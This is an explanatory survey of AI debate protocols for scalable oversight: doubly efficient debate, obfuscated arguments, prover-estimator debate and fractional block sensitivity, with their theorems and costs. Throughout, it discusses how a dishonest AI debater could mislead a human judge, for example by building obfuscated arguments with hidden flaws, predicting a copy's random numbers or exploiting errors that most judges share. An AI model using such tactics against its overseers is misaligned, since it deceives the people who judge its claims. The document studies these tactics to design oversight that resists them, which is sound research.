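Here Alice commits to every entry by writing the transcript before Bob attacks. The formal definition also allows separate copies of either debater to be questioned. With language models, this means running several copies or deleting the earlier messages before asking one model again.

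### When the judges disagree

Experts will not all agree on what counts as a clear flaw, so Theorem 6.2 treats each answer as random, as if the verifier asked a randomly chosen person. The program's output is then random too, and it must be "yes" with probability above 2/3 when the claim is true and below 1/3 when it is false.

The transcript protocol fails when answers are random. If three quarters of experts would call a study flawed, both "flawed" and "not flawed" are possible answers, and Alice could write whichever suits her. No single entry would be wrong, but with 4,000 such choices she could steer the result. The new protocol instead has her state the probability of each answer, then draws the answer at random using those probabilities.

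1. Alice states the probability p̂ that the next entry is 1, given the entries so far.
2. Alice and Bob each supply a random number between 0 and 1 through a copy that has not seen the other's number.
3. They add the two numbers and drop the whole part. The next entry is 1 if the result is at most p̂, and 0 otherwise.
4. Bob may stop the debate if he thinks p̂ is wrong. The verifier then puts the question to many people. Alice wins if the share who answer 1 is close enough to p̂, and Bob wins if it is not.

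If Bob never stops the debate, the last entry decides it.

Suppose Alice says that 3/4 of experts would call study 1,207 flawed. The copies supply 0.70 and 0.45, which add up to 1.15. Removing the whole-number part leaves 0.15, which is below 0.75, so the entry is "flawed" and the program drops the study. The draw is fair if at least one debater picks at random, because adding a uniformly random number to any fixed number and removing the whole-number part gives a uniformly random result. The draw is not fair if Alice can predict Bob's number, which may not be hard if both are copies of one model.

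### How much may a verdict shift?

Alice could still exaggerate every probability slightly. The verifier estimates shares from samples, so it cannot detect a very small error, and thousands of small errors in the same direction might change the answer. The protocol therefore needs an assumption about the program, called a Lipschitz condition. A program M is K-Lipschitz at an oracle O if, for every other oracle O′,

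sup_x |Pr[M^O(x) = 1] − Pr[M^O′(x) = 1]| < K · sup_z |Pr[O(z) = 1] − Pr[O′(z) = 1]|,

where "sup" means the largest value over all inputs x or all questions z. If a change of judges shifts the probabilities by at most 0.1 percentage points on any question, the program's chance of saying "yes" shifts by less than K times 0.1 points.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast an average with an XOR, which is 1 if the number of yes answers is odd and 0 otherwise. Suppose 1,000 people would all answer no. If each instead answers yes with probability 0.1%, the average rises by 0.1 percentage points, while the chance of an odd count rises from 0 to 43%. K is about 1 for the average and about 1,000 for the XOR. They argue that a result this fragile means little, because any real survey contains errors of that size.

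This defence is weaker for the paper's motivating example, a contract in which every passage must be right. Suppose the contract has 1,000 good passages, people are certain to approve each one, and the program passes the contract only if the person asked about each passage approves. If the chance of a mistaken objection rises from zero to 0.1% per passage, the contract's chance of passing falls from 100% to 37%. K is again about 1,000, but few people would call it meaningless to ask whether every passage is right.

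A better program can solve much of this problem by asking 25 people about each passage and going with the majority. Even if one person in ten objected to every passage, the contract would still pass more than 999 times in 1,000. The debaters have to predict the extra answers, which adds to their work, but people answer only if Bob disputes a step. The majority vote does not help with a passage on which opinion is evenly split.

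Chen and colleagues also assume that the program tolerates some error in human answers, but they require instead that its output stay the same when a small fraction of the answers change. The contract with 25 votes per passage has a small K when opinion on each passage is clear, but it fails their condition because changing 13 of the 25,000 answers, all on one passage, is enough to overturn the result.

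### When does the noisy version save effort?

A program of T steps always satisfies the Lipschitz condition for some K proportional to T, so the condition excludes no program. K determines how many answers the verifier needs. The verifier has to measure shares to within about 1/K, and measuring a share to within a margin δ takes roughly 1/δ² answers, so it needs on the order of K² answers.

Running the program with people in place of the oracle takes at most T answers, so debate saves human effort only if K² is smaller than T. As programs get longer, K has to grow more slowly than the square root of T, which the paper writes as K = o(√T). If K grows in proportion to T, debate needs about T² answers, far more than if people made every judgement themselves.

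The best case is a K that stays constant as T grows, because the number of answers is then constant too. The paper states that number. It sets d = 150K, rounded up, and has the verifier collect

r = 192 d² log 100

answers when Bob stops the debate. With K = 1, d is 150. The logarithm has to be the natural one, about 4.605, for the error bound in the proof to hold. So r = 192 × 22,500 × 4.605, or about 20 million. To settle whether study 1,207 has a clear flaw, the verifier would have to ask 20 million times.

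At K = 10, the figure is about 2 billion answers. It doesn't grow with T, but it is far too large to be useful for the caffeine question, because people could judge all 4,000 studies with 4,000 answers. With these constants and K = 1, debate saves human effort only in programs that need more than 20 million judgements. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), which uses this protocol as a worked example, describes the protocol's value in terms of computations that the verifier could not feasibly perform itself, and any saving would come in those cases.

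The proof does not use optimised constants. Replacing its loose bound on sampling error with Hoeffding's inequality, which is sharper and standard, would cut the 20 million to about 3.3 million. Then setting d to 30 instead of 150 would reduce it to about 130,000, with slightly weaker soundness. The number also shrinks if the relevant judges are a fixed panel of 500 experts with settled opinions, because asking each expert once gives the exact share. A practical protocol would need changes of this kind.

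### Where 3/5 and 2/5 come from

The theorem gives completeness 3/5 and soundness 2/5. In the soundness case, Bob stops the debate if Alice's probability differs from his own estimate by at least 1/(2d). With K = 1, that is a third of a percentage point, and an error of half a point or more will almost certainly make him stop. The verifier will then almost certainly side with him. Bob may not stop the debate over smaller errors, but a run with only such errors looks like an honest run of the program with slightly different judges. By the Lipschitz condition, that difference in judges changes the final probability by less than K/d, which is at most 1/150.

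The bound on accepting a false claim is then

1/3 + 1/150 + 1/25 + 1/50 = 2/5.

The program may err with probability up to 1/3, and the last two terms account for unlucky samples. The matching calculation for true claims gives about 0.63, rounded down to 3/5 in the theorem.

A 40% chance of accepting a falsehood is too high, so the verifier has to repeat the debate and take the majority result. About 500 repetitions bring the error below 1 in 20,000. If Bob stops all 500 debates, the verifier has to collect r answers in each one.

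The authors also checked the main proof in Lean 4, a language in which a program verifies every step of a mathematical argument. They say they did this mainly to learn Lean. The Lean version has different constants, which they advise readers to trust over the paper's when in doubt. According to *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the notes that accompany the code, the Lean version covers the protocol's correctness and counts only questions to the oracle as running time. It also uses a slightly weaker Lipschitz assumption, which makes the theorem slightly stronger.

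The code draws each entry from a trusted random source instead of having the debaters supply numbers. The computer check therefore does not cover the joint coin toss, the step that relies on independent copies. In *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, a post to other Lean users, Irving (2023) called the result fairly simple and the paper "just a baby step". The Lean version gives soundness as 3/5 instead of 2/5 only because it uses a different convention. Irving explained to another user that the 3/5 is a probability of success, which only needs to exceed 1/2.

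### When the model also writes the plan

So far, the researcher has supplied the plan. In the last version of the protocol, the researcher only asks whether caffeine improves learning, and Alice has to produce a plan, justify each step and then carry out the plan. Complexity theorists call the plan and its justification a witness, meaning extra information that makes a claim checkable. The program M checks that every step of the justification is clearly correct and then executes the plan. Alice and Bob debate the run of M using the transcript protocol or the noisy one, and all the bounds stay essentially the same.

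If the claim is false, M accepts no witness (or, with noisy judges, accepts any given witness with probability below 1/3). Bob therefore only has to find a fault in the plan Alice proposes, and doesn't need a better one of his own.

This version of the theorem limits the time an honest debater needs to defend a claim once she has the witness. The limit excludes the work of finding a good plan, which may be the hardest part. An honest Alice who cannot find one will lose even though her claim is true.

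The debate also now settles a different question, which is whether some acceptable plan leads to "yes". Meta-analysts have much freedom in choosing which studies to include and which model to fit, so two defensible plans may lead to opposite conclusions. Both answers then have a witness, and the debate will confirm whichever one Alice was assigned to defend. To prevent this, M would have to reject plans that Alice chose for their result, and the people who judge the justification would have to be able to recognise such plans.

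### A written argument that people can check

In all these protocols, Alice must be able to produce an argument that a person could check in full, given enough time. For cross-examination, she has to write the whole argument out. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers the objection that AI systems may reason in ways that don't break down into steps a person can check. The post responds with the extended Church–Turing thesis, the conjecture that an ordinary computer can simulate any other computation with at most a polynomial slowdown. Human judgement and the AI system's reasoning are both computations, so a version of that reasoning in steps a person can check should exist and be at most polynomially longer.

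A human-checkable argument may be far too long even if it is only polynomially longer than the system's own computation. If the system needs a million steps and the human-checkable version needs the square of that, Alice has to write out 10¹² steps. The post describes a hypothetical model that has learned fast shortcuts from its training data, while a human-checkable argument for the same answer would be about as long as the entire dataset. For example, a model might recognise fabricated data in a caffeine trial from patterns across millions of papers, but be unable to justify this to a person without going through those papers.

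Alice could try to save work by spelling out a step only when Bob challenges it. This fails if she makes what the post calls an obfuscated argument, one with a flaw that neither of them can locate.

### Predicting people, including their mistakes

The honest debaters also have to predict human judgement very accurately. In the noisy protocol with K = 1, the proof holds only if Alice's stated probabilities are within 1/1,200 of the true ones, which is less than a tenth of a percentage point. If she honestly estimates that 74% of experts would call a study flawed and the true figure is 75%, a dishonest Bob can stop the debate and almost certainly win.

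In the proof, the honest debaters reach this accuracy by repeatedly sampling their own predictions. A program of a million steps requires about 80 million simulated answers per judgement, which is feasible only in the sense that it is polynomial. A model that could state the probability directly would not need to sample, but its answer would still have to be accurate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption may overestimate AI systems' abilities and leave open whether approximate predictions would be enough.

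Another limitation is that the random oracle used to model human judgement can represent disagreement between people but not a mistake that most of them share. If 80% of experts overlook the same statistical error, then 80% is the correct probability for Alice to state, and an honest Bob has no grounds to stop her. The protocol will reliably reach those experts' conclusion. In their conference slides, Brown-Cohen and colleagues warn that debaters may exploit questions that human judges systematically get wrong. They ask in their paper whether debate could still work if the oracle gave wrong answers to a limited set of questions, chosen either at random or in the worst possible way, but their theorems cover neither case.

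## What if the liar hides a flaw that nobody can find?

Doubly efficient debate relies on Alice writing out her entire argument. If the argument is too long to write out, she expands only the parts that Bob challenges, and a dishonest Alice can then hide an error where neither of them can find it.

### What happened when people debated physics

In 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that human debaters could hide such a flaw when arguing about ordinary questions. In their experiments, people argued for right and wrong answers to physics problems before a lay judge. To find judges who were attentive but couldn't solve the problems alone, the team accepted only people who answered all five questions on a critical reasoning test correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong. The rules already blocked several simpler tricks, such as giving evasive answers or changing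 the meaning of a word halfway through.

The new trick was to support a wrong answer with subclaims, support those with further subclaims, and continue until the argument was a large tree of small statements, nearly all of them true. The honest debater knew that the answer was wrong but could not say which statement was false. At the early branch points, the debater could not tell which half of the tree contained the mistake, and could not easily find it without reading every statement. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a debater could build such a tree for every physics problem they had studied.

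An argument whose flaws nobody can find is called an obfuscated argument. A few flawed steps are enough to invalidate it. Both debaters know that its conclusion is false, but neither knows where the flaws are, and the argument is too long to search. The honest debater can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

But a dishonest debater can say the same about a sound argument. Barnes and Christiano began writing out honest arguments for comparison, and these were also long and fragile. One had about 30 statements with less than half of its tree expanded. The largest disagreement over any of its final statements was between probabilities of roughly 100% and 96%. The judge would often have had to be at least 99% sure to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask.

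This evidence is qualitative, since the post describes the arguments but gives no error rates for judges. When a reader asked in the comments whether other experts could find the flaws, the reply was that the team had not tested this systematically.

The post also shows how to build such arguments in formal logic. Suppose Alice must defend a false statement F. She picks a statement G that she thinks is about 50% likely to be true and makes two claims that together imply F, "G" and "if G, then F". Exactly one of them is false, the second if G is true and the first if G is false. In logic, an "if" statement with a false first half counts as true. If she chooses new statements with some care, she can split both claims again so that true claims produce only true subclaims. After ten rounds of splitting, the tree has 1,024 final claims, exactly one of which is false.

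### A number with hidden factors

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) explains the problem with an example from cryptography. A number x is the product of two secret primes, each about 300 digits long. The Miller–Rabin test quickly shows that x is not prime but does not reveal its factors. Nobody knows a fast way to find them, and the RSA cryptosystem relies on this.

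Alice falsely claims that x is prime. The smaller factor of a composite number is never larger than its square root, so she divides the numbers from 2 to √x into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor of x. Exactly one of these ten claims is false. Both debaters know this because they can run a primality test, but Bob cannot tell which one is false without factoring x. If he guesses, Alice divides the range he picked into ten smaller ones, and her claims about those are probably all true. To expose the lie, Bob would have to guess right about 300 times in a row.

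Alice couldn't find the false claim either. She needed no special knowledge to set this trap, since dividing a range into ten parts takes almost no work.

Barnes and Christiano, who used a similar example, do not think it would cause trouble in a real debate. Bob could explain to the judge that factors are hard to find, so his failure to find one does not show that Alice is right. A mistake in the proof behind the primality test would be much easier to spot, so if Alice cannot point to one, the proof is probably sound. The physics arguments gave the judge no similar way to tell whether a flaw would be easy to find.

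### The assumption that fails

A Bob with unlimited computing power would factor x and point to the right range. The theorems showing that debate can decide any problem in PSPACE, or in NEXP with cross-examination, assume that the honest debater can do this kind of computation at every step. Barnes and Christiano never expected real debaters to have unlimited computing power, but they hoped that a clever model would be able to find the few parts of a huge argument that matter and show them to a judge.

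They came to think this hope was too optimistic. They concluded that if the honest debater is limited to polynomial time, the judge can essentially trust only conclusions in the class MA. These are claims with a proof that is short enough for the debater to write down and that a polynomial-time verifier can check using random coin flips. MA is probably far smaller than PSPACE.

Giving Bob as much computing power as Alice does not solve the problem, because in these cases refuting the lie is much harder than telling it. Bob also cannot always win by presenting a better argument, because what he has learned from many examples may not fit into an argument that a layperson could check. That knowledge may also be of little use for finding a flaw in an argument that uses different reasoning.

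### Asking Bob for probabilities

Brown-Cohen and colleagues respond with prover–estimator debate, which gives Bob, the estimator, an easier task. He estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true instead of having to find the flaw, and Alice, the prover, has to show that his estimates are wrong.

1. Alice answers the question with yes or no. Bob states the probability that the right answer is yes.
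2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too low, about right or too high. She then breaks the claim into q subclaims.
3. Bob states probabilities for the subclaims, including how the answers depend on one another.
4. A trusted random source draws answers to the subclaims from Bob's probabilities. A fixed rule, such as a majority vote, combines them into an answer to the claim. Alice wins the difference between this answer (1 or 0) and Bob's earlier probability if it lies in the direction she predicted, and loses it if it lies in the other direction.
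5. Alice picks one subclaim, and the debate continues with it from step 2, for d rounds in total.
6. A person judges the last subclaim, and Alice wins or loses the difference between that judgement and Bob's probability in the same way.

Alice also gets a small starting reward if an answer drawn from Bob's first probability matches her own. Bob loses whatever Alice wins. The stakes grow by a constant factor each round, so the human judgement at the end counts most.

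For example, suppose Alice defends a false claim with an obfuscated argument made of 100 subclaims, all of which must be true for the argument to hold. One is false, and neither debater has any idea which. Under the old rules, Bob would pick a subclaim at random and miss the flaw 99% of the time. Now he says that the main claim is false, that exactly one subclaim is false, and that each subclaim is therefore 99% likely to be true. These statements are consistent, so Alice wins nothing in step 4.

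Alice can still bet that Bob's 99% is too low for subclaim 17. If a person then judges the subclaim, she wins 0.01 when it is true and loses 0.99 when it is false. It is true 99 times in 100, so she breaks even on average. Bob's ignorance of the flaw no longer hurts him, because Alice doesn't know about it either.

### Why a true argument has to be sturdy

A dishonest Bob can give the same reply to an honest Alice. Suppose all 100 subclaims are true, and Bob again says that one of them is false but gives each a 99% probability of being true. Alice knows they are all true, but she can win only 0.01 on whichever subclaim she picks. Bob's denial of the main claim also takes away her starting reward. For Bob to lose more than he gains from this lie, the stakes would have to grow about a hundredfold in each round, which would leave almost nothing at stake at the start.

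An honest Alice therefore needs an argument in which small errors stay small. Let M be the rule that combines the answers, and let z\* be the list of correct answers to the q subclaims. The rule is ρ-stable at that step if, for every ε and every way of drawing a list of answers z at random,

Pr[zᵢ ≠ z\*ᵢ] ≤ ε for every subclaim i implies Pr[M(z) ≠ M(z\*)] ≤ ρε.

If Bob is off by at most ε on each subclaim, the probability he implies for the whole claim is off by at most ρε. When all 100 subclaims must hold, the errors can add up, so ρ = 100. When a majority vote decides among three subclaims and two are true, an error on either true one changes the result, so ρ = 2. The protocol multiplies the stakes by ρ in each round.

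In this example, ρ = 2 and there are two rounds of such majority votes before the human check. The right answer is yes, but Bob gives it a probability of 0.2, an error of 0.8. The table shows what Alice wins on average, depending on when Bob starts telling the truth.

| Bob tells the truth | Start (stake 1/8) | Round 1 (1/4) | Round 2 (1/2) | Human check (1) | Alice's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
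| from the start | 0.125 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.125 |
| from round 1 | 0.025 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.225 |
| from round 2 | 0.025 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.225 |
| never | 0.025 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.225 |

To keep his round 1 answers consistent with his 0.2, Bob has to be off by at least 0.4 on some subclaim, because an error can at most double at each level up. Alice knows the correct answers and picks that subclaim. In round 2, he has to be off by at least 0.2. His minimum error halves while the stake doubles, so he loses 0.2 whenever his lie is exposed. The lie saved him only 0.1 at the start, so he would have done better to be honest.

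### Why Alice cannot beat Bob's estimates

In the example with 100 subclaims, Alice knew nothing about where the flaw was, but usually she will know something. Suppose Bob rates many subclaims at 90%, and Alice can recognise a group of them in which only 60% are true. By betting "too high" on that group, she would win an average of 0.3 per bet. Bob has to lower his estimates for the group to 60% and make a similar correction for every other pattern Alice can detect.

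Brown-Cohen and colleagues make this precise with outcome indistinguishability, a concept that Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2021. A test is a small program that can make a few calls to Alice's strategy. It takes the subclaims, Bob's probabilities and a list of answers, and returns a number between −1 and 1. Bob's probabilities are indistinguishable from the truth if, for every test, replacing the true answers with answers drawn from his probabilities changes the average result over the questions that come up in training by at most δ.

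The proof constructs such a Bob by online gradient descent, a method that improves a guess through many small corrections. It starts with a Bob who considers all 2^q combinations of answers equally likely. If some test can tell his probabilities from the truth by δ or more, the proof shifts them slightly in the direction the test indicates, and repeats this until no test succeeds. By a standard theorem, the average remaining gap after T corrections is at most proportional to 1/√T. Every successful test shows a gap of at least δ, so the process must stop after at most a number of corrections proportional to 1/δ². For each new claim, the finished Bob only has to replay the list of corrections, calling Alice's strategy as he goes.

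This procedure proves that Bob exists but gives no way to train him. Each correction compares his probabilities with the true answers, which would take too much computation to find. Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that the algorithm "cannot be run". They use it to bound how large the finished Bob has to be. Whether ordinary training would find him is an empirical question.

Once Bob passes every test, Alice's winnings are small, because her reward in each round is the result of a test. If the answers drawn in step 4 were true, she could profit only by picking subclaims where she could predict the direction of the error in Bob's previous estimates, and another test would have detected that. Each error is at most δ, so she wins less than 2δ per round. Her only other source of profit is her starting reward, which on average depends on how often her answers are right.

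### The two theorems

The theorems use these quantities:

- n is the length of a question x in bits, and μ is the distribution from which questions come.
- L(x) is the correct answer to x, and A(x) is Alice's answer.
- d is the number of rounds, q the number of subclaims per step, and ρ the stability bound.
- 𝒜 is the set of strategies available to Alice.
- V is Alice's total payoff.
- γ is the share of questions on which an assumption may fail.
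- η is a small amount that Alice may win undeservedly.

The first assumption is that some strategy in 𝒜 correctly answers the question and every subclaim that can arise from it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call such a question 𝒜-provable. The second assumption is that Alice's decomposition is ρ-stable.

Theorem 6.1 has two halves:

- **Completeness:** if each assumption holds on at least a share 1 − γ of questions, some strategy A in 𝒜 earns E[V] ≥ 1/ρ^(d+1) on at least a share 1 − 2γ of questions, against every B, however large. The average here is only over the protocol's random draws.
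- **Soundness:** for every A in 𝒜, there is a B of size O(q · 2^(3q) · n · d²/η²), able to call A as a subroutine, such that E[V] ≤ Pr[A(x) = L(x)]/ρ^(d+1) + η. Here the average also runs over questions drawn from μ.

Only completeness depends on the two assumptions, so the soundness bound still applies if Alice lies with an unstable argument whose subclaims nobody can answer. The harm from instability is that the protocol rejects some true claims, because it treats true but unstable arguments like obfuscated ones.

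Theorem 6.2 turns the two halves into a statement about equilibrium. Suppose each assumption fails on at most a share ε of questions, and set η = ε/ρ^(d+1). Then in every Stackelberg equilibrium with Alice as the leader,

Pr[A(x) = L(x)] > 1 − 5ε.

The equilibrium may be approximate, as long as neither player could gain more than ε/ρ^(d+1) by switching.

This guarantee is weaker than the soundness of an interactive proof, in which one verifier works against all liars. The theorem guarantees a suitable Bob only for a fixed Alice, and if she changes her strategy, he may need to change his. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend several training updates to Bob for every update to Alice. They also suggest monitoring Alice's average payoff during training, since a low payoff would show that training had failed. A high payoff is reassuring only if Bob is close to his best response, because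 Alice will also win often against a Bob who has not caught up with her.

Soundness also holds only on average over questions, so the bound hardly changes if Alice lies on just the 2% of questions that are dangerous. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removes both limitations with a different protocol based on fractional block sensitivity, a measure equivalent to ρ.

Finally, Bob must be able to run Alice's strategy. A reader asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob does not. Irving replied that the theory assumes both have the same heuristics, as two copies of one model would, and that a stronger or very different Alice could make arguments Bob can't defend against. The theorem covers an Alice who planted the flaw herself only because Bob can consult her strategy when he makes his estimates.

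### The error in the first version

The protocol first appeared in June 2025, when *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) summarised the original preprint. The preprint's main theorem was wrong. According to a footnote in the July 2026 revision, Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected the error, which was in the definition of stability.

The first definition used conditional probabilities, which are Bob's probabilities for each subclaim given the answers drawn for the earlier ones. If all of these were within ε of the truth, the error in the combined answer had to stay below ρε. The main theorem set ρ to 1/2, so an argument had to shrink errors at every step. The revision instead uses marginal probabilities, which are Bob's overall probabilities for each subclaim.

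The two definitions give different results when Bob's errors are correlated. Suppose three subclaims are all true and the rule is a majority vote. Bob assigns a 10% chance to all three being false and a 90% chance to all three being true. His marginal probability for each subclaim and his probability for the vote are both off by 0.1. But if the first subclaim is drawn as "false", his conditional probability for the second is 0, even though it is true. The first definition limits the damage only when every conditional error is small, so it gives no useful limit here. Alice cannot count on exploiting the large error, because it appears in only one draw out of ten.

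Marginal probabilities cover this case, but ρ can no longer be below 1, since Bob can always make several subclaims fail together. The revised theorem holds for any ρ, with a penalty factor of ρ^(d+1).

### What would Bob cost?

Take three subclaims per step (q = 3), ρ = 2, ten rounds (d = 10) and ε = 0.1. Then

η = ε/ρ^(d+1) = 0.1/2,048 ≈ 0.00005,

and 1/η² is about 420 million. The other factors in the bound on Bob's size are q · 2^(3q) = 3 · 512 = 1,536, d² = 100, and n. Altogether that makes about 64 trillion times n. For a question of 1,000 bits, Bob would be a circuit with about 6 × 10¹⁶ gates, each of which may be a complete run of Alice's strategy. The O(…) notation also hides constant factors, so the true figure could be considerably different.

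The tree in this example has only 3¹⁰ = 59,049 final claims. Checking them all would take far less work than the theorem allows Bob, but it would require 59,049 human judgements instead of one per debate. At ε = 0.1, Theorem 6.2 guarantees only that Alice is right more than 50% of the time, and a coin toss achieves 50% on yes/no questions. A 95% guarantee requires ε = 0.01, which makes the bound 100 times larger.

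More rounds don't help with these values either. Each additional round multiplies the bound by at least ρ² = 4 but the size of the tree by only 3. If all three subclaims are true at every step, a majority vote has ρ = 1.5, and each round multiplies the bound by a little over 2.25. The bound then eventually falls below the size of the tree, but for questions of 1,000 bits and a hidden constant of 1, this takes about 100 rounds, by which point the tree has about 10⁴⁸ final claims.

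To save work sooner, q would have to be much larger than ρ. But Bob must store a probability for each of the 2^q combinations of answers, so the factor 2^(3q) exceeds a billion at q = 10. It would be about 10⁸⁹ if the subclaims were 99 published studies. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore treat q as a small constant.

These figures are upper limits from a proof, and a trained Bob might need far less. Brown-Cohen and colleagues ask whether matching lower limits exist but do not give any. The protocol's advantage is clearer in the training signal. If Bob picked subclaims at random in an ordinary recursive debate, he would find a single hidden flaw once in 59,049 debates. In this protocol, an honest Alice has an expected reward of 1/2,048 per debate, and an Alice who always lies gets at most about a tenth of that against a well-fitted Bob.

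### How much of the problem remains?

Barnes commented under Brown-Cohen and Irving's post that she was "really impressed by the technical work", but she didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break questions into parts. She also found the paper's title a bit misleading and expected the authors to change it, but the title is the same in the 2026 revision.

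Pfau, a researcher working with Irving on debate, asked why this was not a significant update, given that liars now lose. Barnes replied that she had always seen completeness as the difficulty. A judge can easily stay safe by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated. The hard part, as she and Christiano had posed it in 2020, is to stay safe without also rejecting honest arguments that are long and fragile, and she did not think the protocol solved their original examples. She read the first version as ruling out any argument in which errors can accumulate, including a proof in which every step must be correct. The revision does not entirely rule out such proofs, but for them ρ equals q, so the reward for honesty is as small as it would be if Bob searched the tree at random.

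Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider stability a natural requirement when people make imprecise judgements. They think we should distrust any argument that depends very precisely on how many such judgements fit together. They point out that researchers doing scientific meta-analyses routinely leave out one study at a time to see whether the conclusion changes. This is a good reason to demand stability from a summary of noisy studies, but a weaker one for a long mathematical proof or a computer program, where a single error can be fatal but each step may be quite clear.

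In their post, Brown-Cohen and Irving also report a theorem, proved for the first definition, that stable arguments exist whenever enough independent evidence supports each basic judgement. The judge would have to know that the evidence is independent. Three studies that use the same faulty dataset look like three pieces of evidence but can all be wrong together, and asking people about each study separately won't reveal this.

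Barnes sees two ways the problem might still be manageable. It may be rare in practice, either because her recipe for building obfuscated arguments doesn't work for arbitrary claims or because debaters can usually find a compact and stable argument for what they know. She finds the first reason plausible and thinks her honest debaters in 2020 may have used the wrong tactics. The second reason has counterexamples, such as a model that has learned to translate a language without ever seeing translations, but they may be uncommon. The other way is to find a protocol that can tell whether the debaters would have noticed a flaw if there had been one. Such a protocol would distinguish the proof behind a primality test, where debaters would notice a flaw, from the list of ranges without factors, where they would not.

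Irving agreed and said that later experiments on debate had been too weak to detect the problem. Pfau proposed a way to test how often stable arguments exist. Two debaters would see a textbook's proof of a theorem and argue about whether it uses a certain other theorem, before a judge who cannot see the proof. A dishonest debater could offer a correct but unusual proof, so the honest one would have to argue from what makes a proof natural. Pfau added that it is unclear what would count as independent evidence in such a debate.

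## What is the best any debate protocol can do with a black-box judge?

In prover–estimator debate, Bob must state a probability for every combination of answers, and a new Alice may require a new Bob. In 2026, Li and colleagues published a protocol that requires less of Bob, who picks one of Alice's subclaims at random, using odds he computes from the structure of her argument. They also proved that no protocol can do much better if human judgement is a black box.

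Their running example is an AI system that has written a social science paper and has to defend one of its statistical assumptions. Suppose everyone agrees to accept the assumption if a majority of 99 published papers are correct and support it. Alice says that 66 of them are correct and do. If the assumption fails this test, at most 49 papers qualify, so at least 17 of her 66 do not. Bob can draw one of the 66 at random, with no prior opinion about any of them, and have at least a 26% chance (17/66) of hitting a false entry. With eleven draws, the chance is at least 96%.

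If Alice had listed only 50 papers, a single false entry would overturn the result, and Bob would have to check all 50. The protocol lets Bob object to an argument this fragile, and Alice then loses.

### Fractional block sensitivity

For rules other than a majority vote, Bob needs a general way to find the right odds. Let f be the rule that combines the answers to q subclaims, and let z be the list of Alice's answers. A set of subclaims, called a block, is sensitive if flipping exactly the answers in it changes f(z). For example, any 17 of Alice's 66 papers form a sensitive block.

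Fractional block sensitivity is the solution of a linear program, which means finding the largest or smallest value of a sum under linear constraints. Each sensitive block B gets a weight w_B, and the program is to

maximise Σ_B w_B, subject to w_B ≥ 0 for every sensitive block B, and Σ_{B containing i} w_B ≤ 1 for every subclaim i.

If ρ is the maximum, dividing the weights by ρ turns them into probabilities, and a liar's best strategy for hiding a lie is to pick a block with these probabilities and put errors in exactly that block. The liar then always reaches a false conclusion, but each subclaim is wrong with probability at most 1/ρ. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that an argument step is ρ-stable exactly when this maximum, taken at the correct answers, is at most ρ.

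Every linear program has a dual, a second program with the same optimal value. Here the dual puts weights t_i on subclaims instead of blocks:

minimise Σ_i t_i, subject to t_i ≥ 0 for every subclaim i, and Σ_{i in B} t_i ≥ 1 for every sensitive block B.

The minimum is again ρ, so dividing the t's by ρ gives Bob's probabilities. The t's in each sensitive block sum to at least 1, so Bob lands in any given sensitive block with probability at least 1/ρ. The liar's weights show that Bob cannot guarantee a higher probability.

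| Rule and Alice's answers | Smallest sensitive blocks | Bob's weights t | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of 99, with 66 true | any 17 of the 66 | 1/17 on each of the 66 | 66/17 ≈ 3.9 |
| AND of 99, all true | any single subclaim | 1 on each of the 99 | 99 |
| Majority of 3, with 2 true | either of the two | 1 on each of the two | 2 |

Li and colleagues give ρ = 4 for a majority vote in which two thirds of the answers are true. This is the limit as the number of papers grows. An AND, which is true only if every subclaim is true, is much easier to check when Alice says it is false. If she names subclaim 17 as the false one, her conclusion can be wrong only if her answer to that subclaim is wrong, so Bob always picks it and ρ = 1.

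The fractional measure differs from the count of whole blocks when all three subclaims in a majority of three are true. A liar needs errors in two subclaims to change the result, and any two pairs of subclaims overlap, so the count of whole blocks is 1. Giving each of the three pairs a weight of 1/2 yields a fractional measure of 1.5. The count of whole blocks can also mislead when arguments are nested. Gilmer, Saks and Srinivasan (2013), in *Composition limits and separating examples for some Boolean function complexity measures*, discuss a six-input rule with a count of 4. When the rule is nested in itself over many levels, the count grows by a factor that approaches 4.5 per level. They prove that under such nesting the count always ends up growing at the same rate as the fractional measure.

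### The protocol

Before the debate, the parties fix the combining rule, the number of subclaims q, the number of levels d and a limit ρ.

1. Alice answers the question.
2. She splits the current claim into q subclaims and answers each of them. If the rule does not turn these answers into the answer she gave for the claim, she loses.
3. Bob solves the dual program for her answers. If the result is above ρ, she loses.
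4. Otherwise, Bob picks subclaim i with probability t_i / Σ_j t_j, and the debate returns to step 2 with that subclaim.
5. After d levels, a person judges the last subclaim. Alice wins if the person agrees with her answer to it.

People must also be able to see that each split is valid, meaning that correct answers to the subclaims would give the correct answer to the claim. The rule may reject a split that is correct but too hard to check, and Alice loses if she proposes one. The query counts below do not include the work of checking splits.

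The limit ρ also determines which true claims Alice can defend. If k of 99 papers support a claim, its sensitivity is k/(k − 49), so at ρ = 4 she needs at least 66 supporting papers. A claim supported by 60 papers is true under the majority rule, but its sensitivity is about 5.5, so she loses unless she finds a less sensitive argument or the parties accept a higher limit and more work.

### How Bob catches a lie he cannot locate

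By Theorem 4.2, if Alice's answer is wrong, she loses with probability at least 1/ρ^d, whatever her strategy. The proof traces the false claim down through the levels.

1. Suppose that Alice is defending a wrong answer at some level and has passed both checks. Let B be the set of subclaims that she has answered wrongly.
2. B cannot be empty. If all her answers to the subclaims were correct, the rule would give the correct answer to the claim, but it gives hers, which is wrong.
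3. B is a sensitive block. Flipping exactly the answers in B makes them all correct, and this changes the result from her wrong answer to the correct one.
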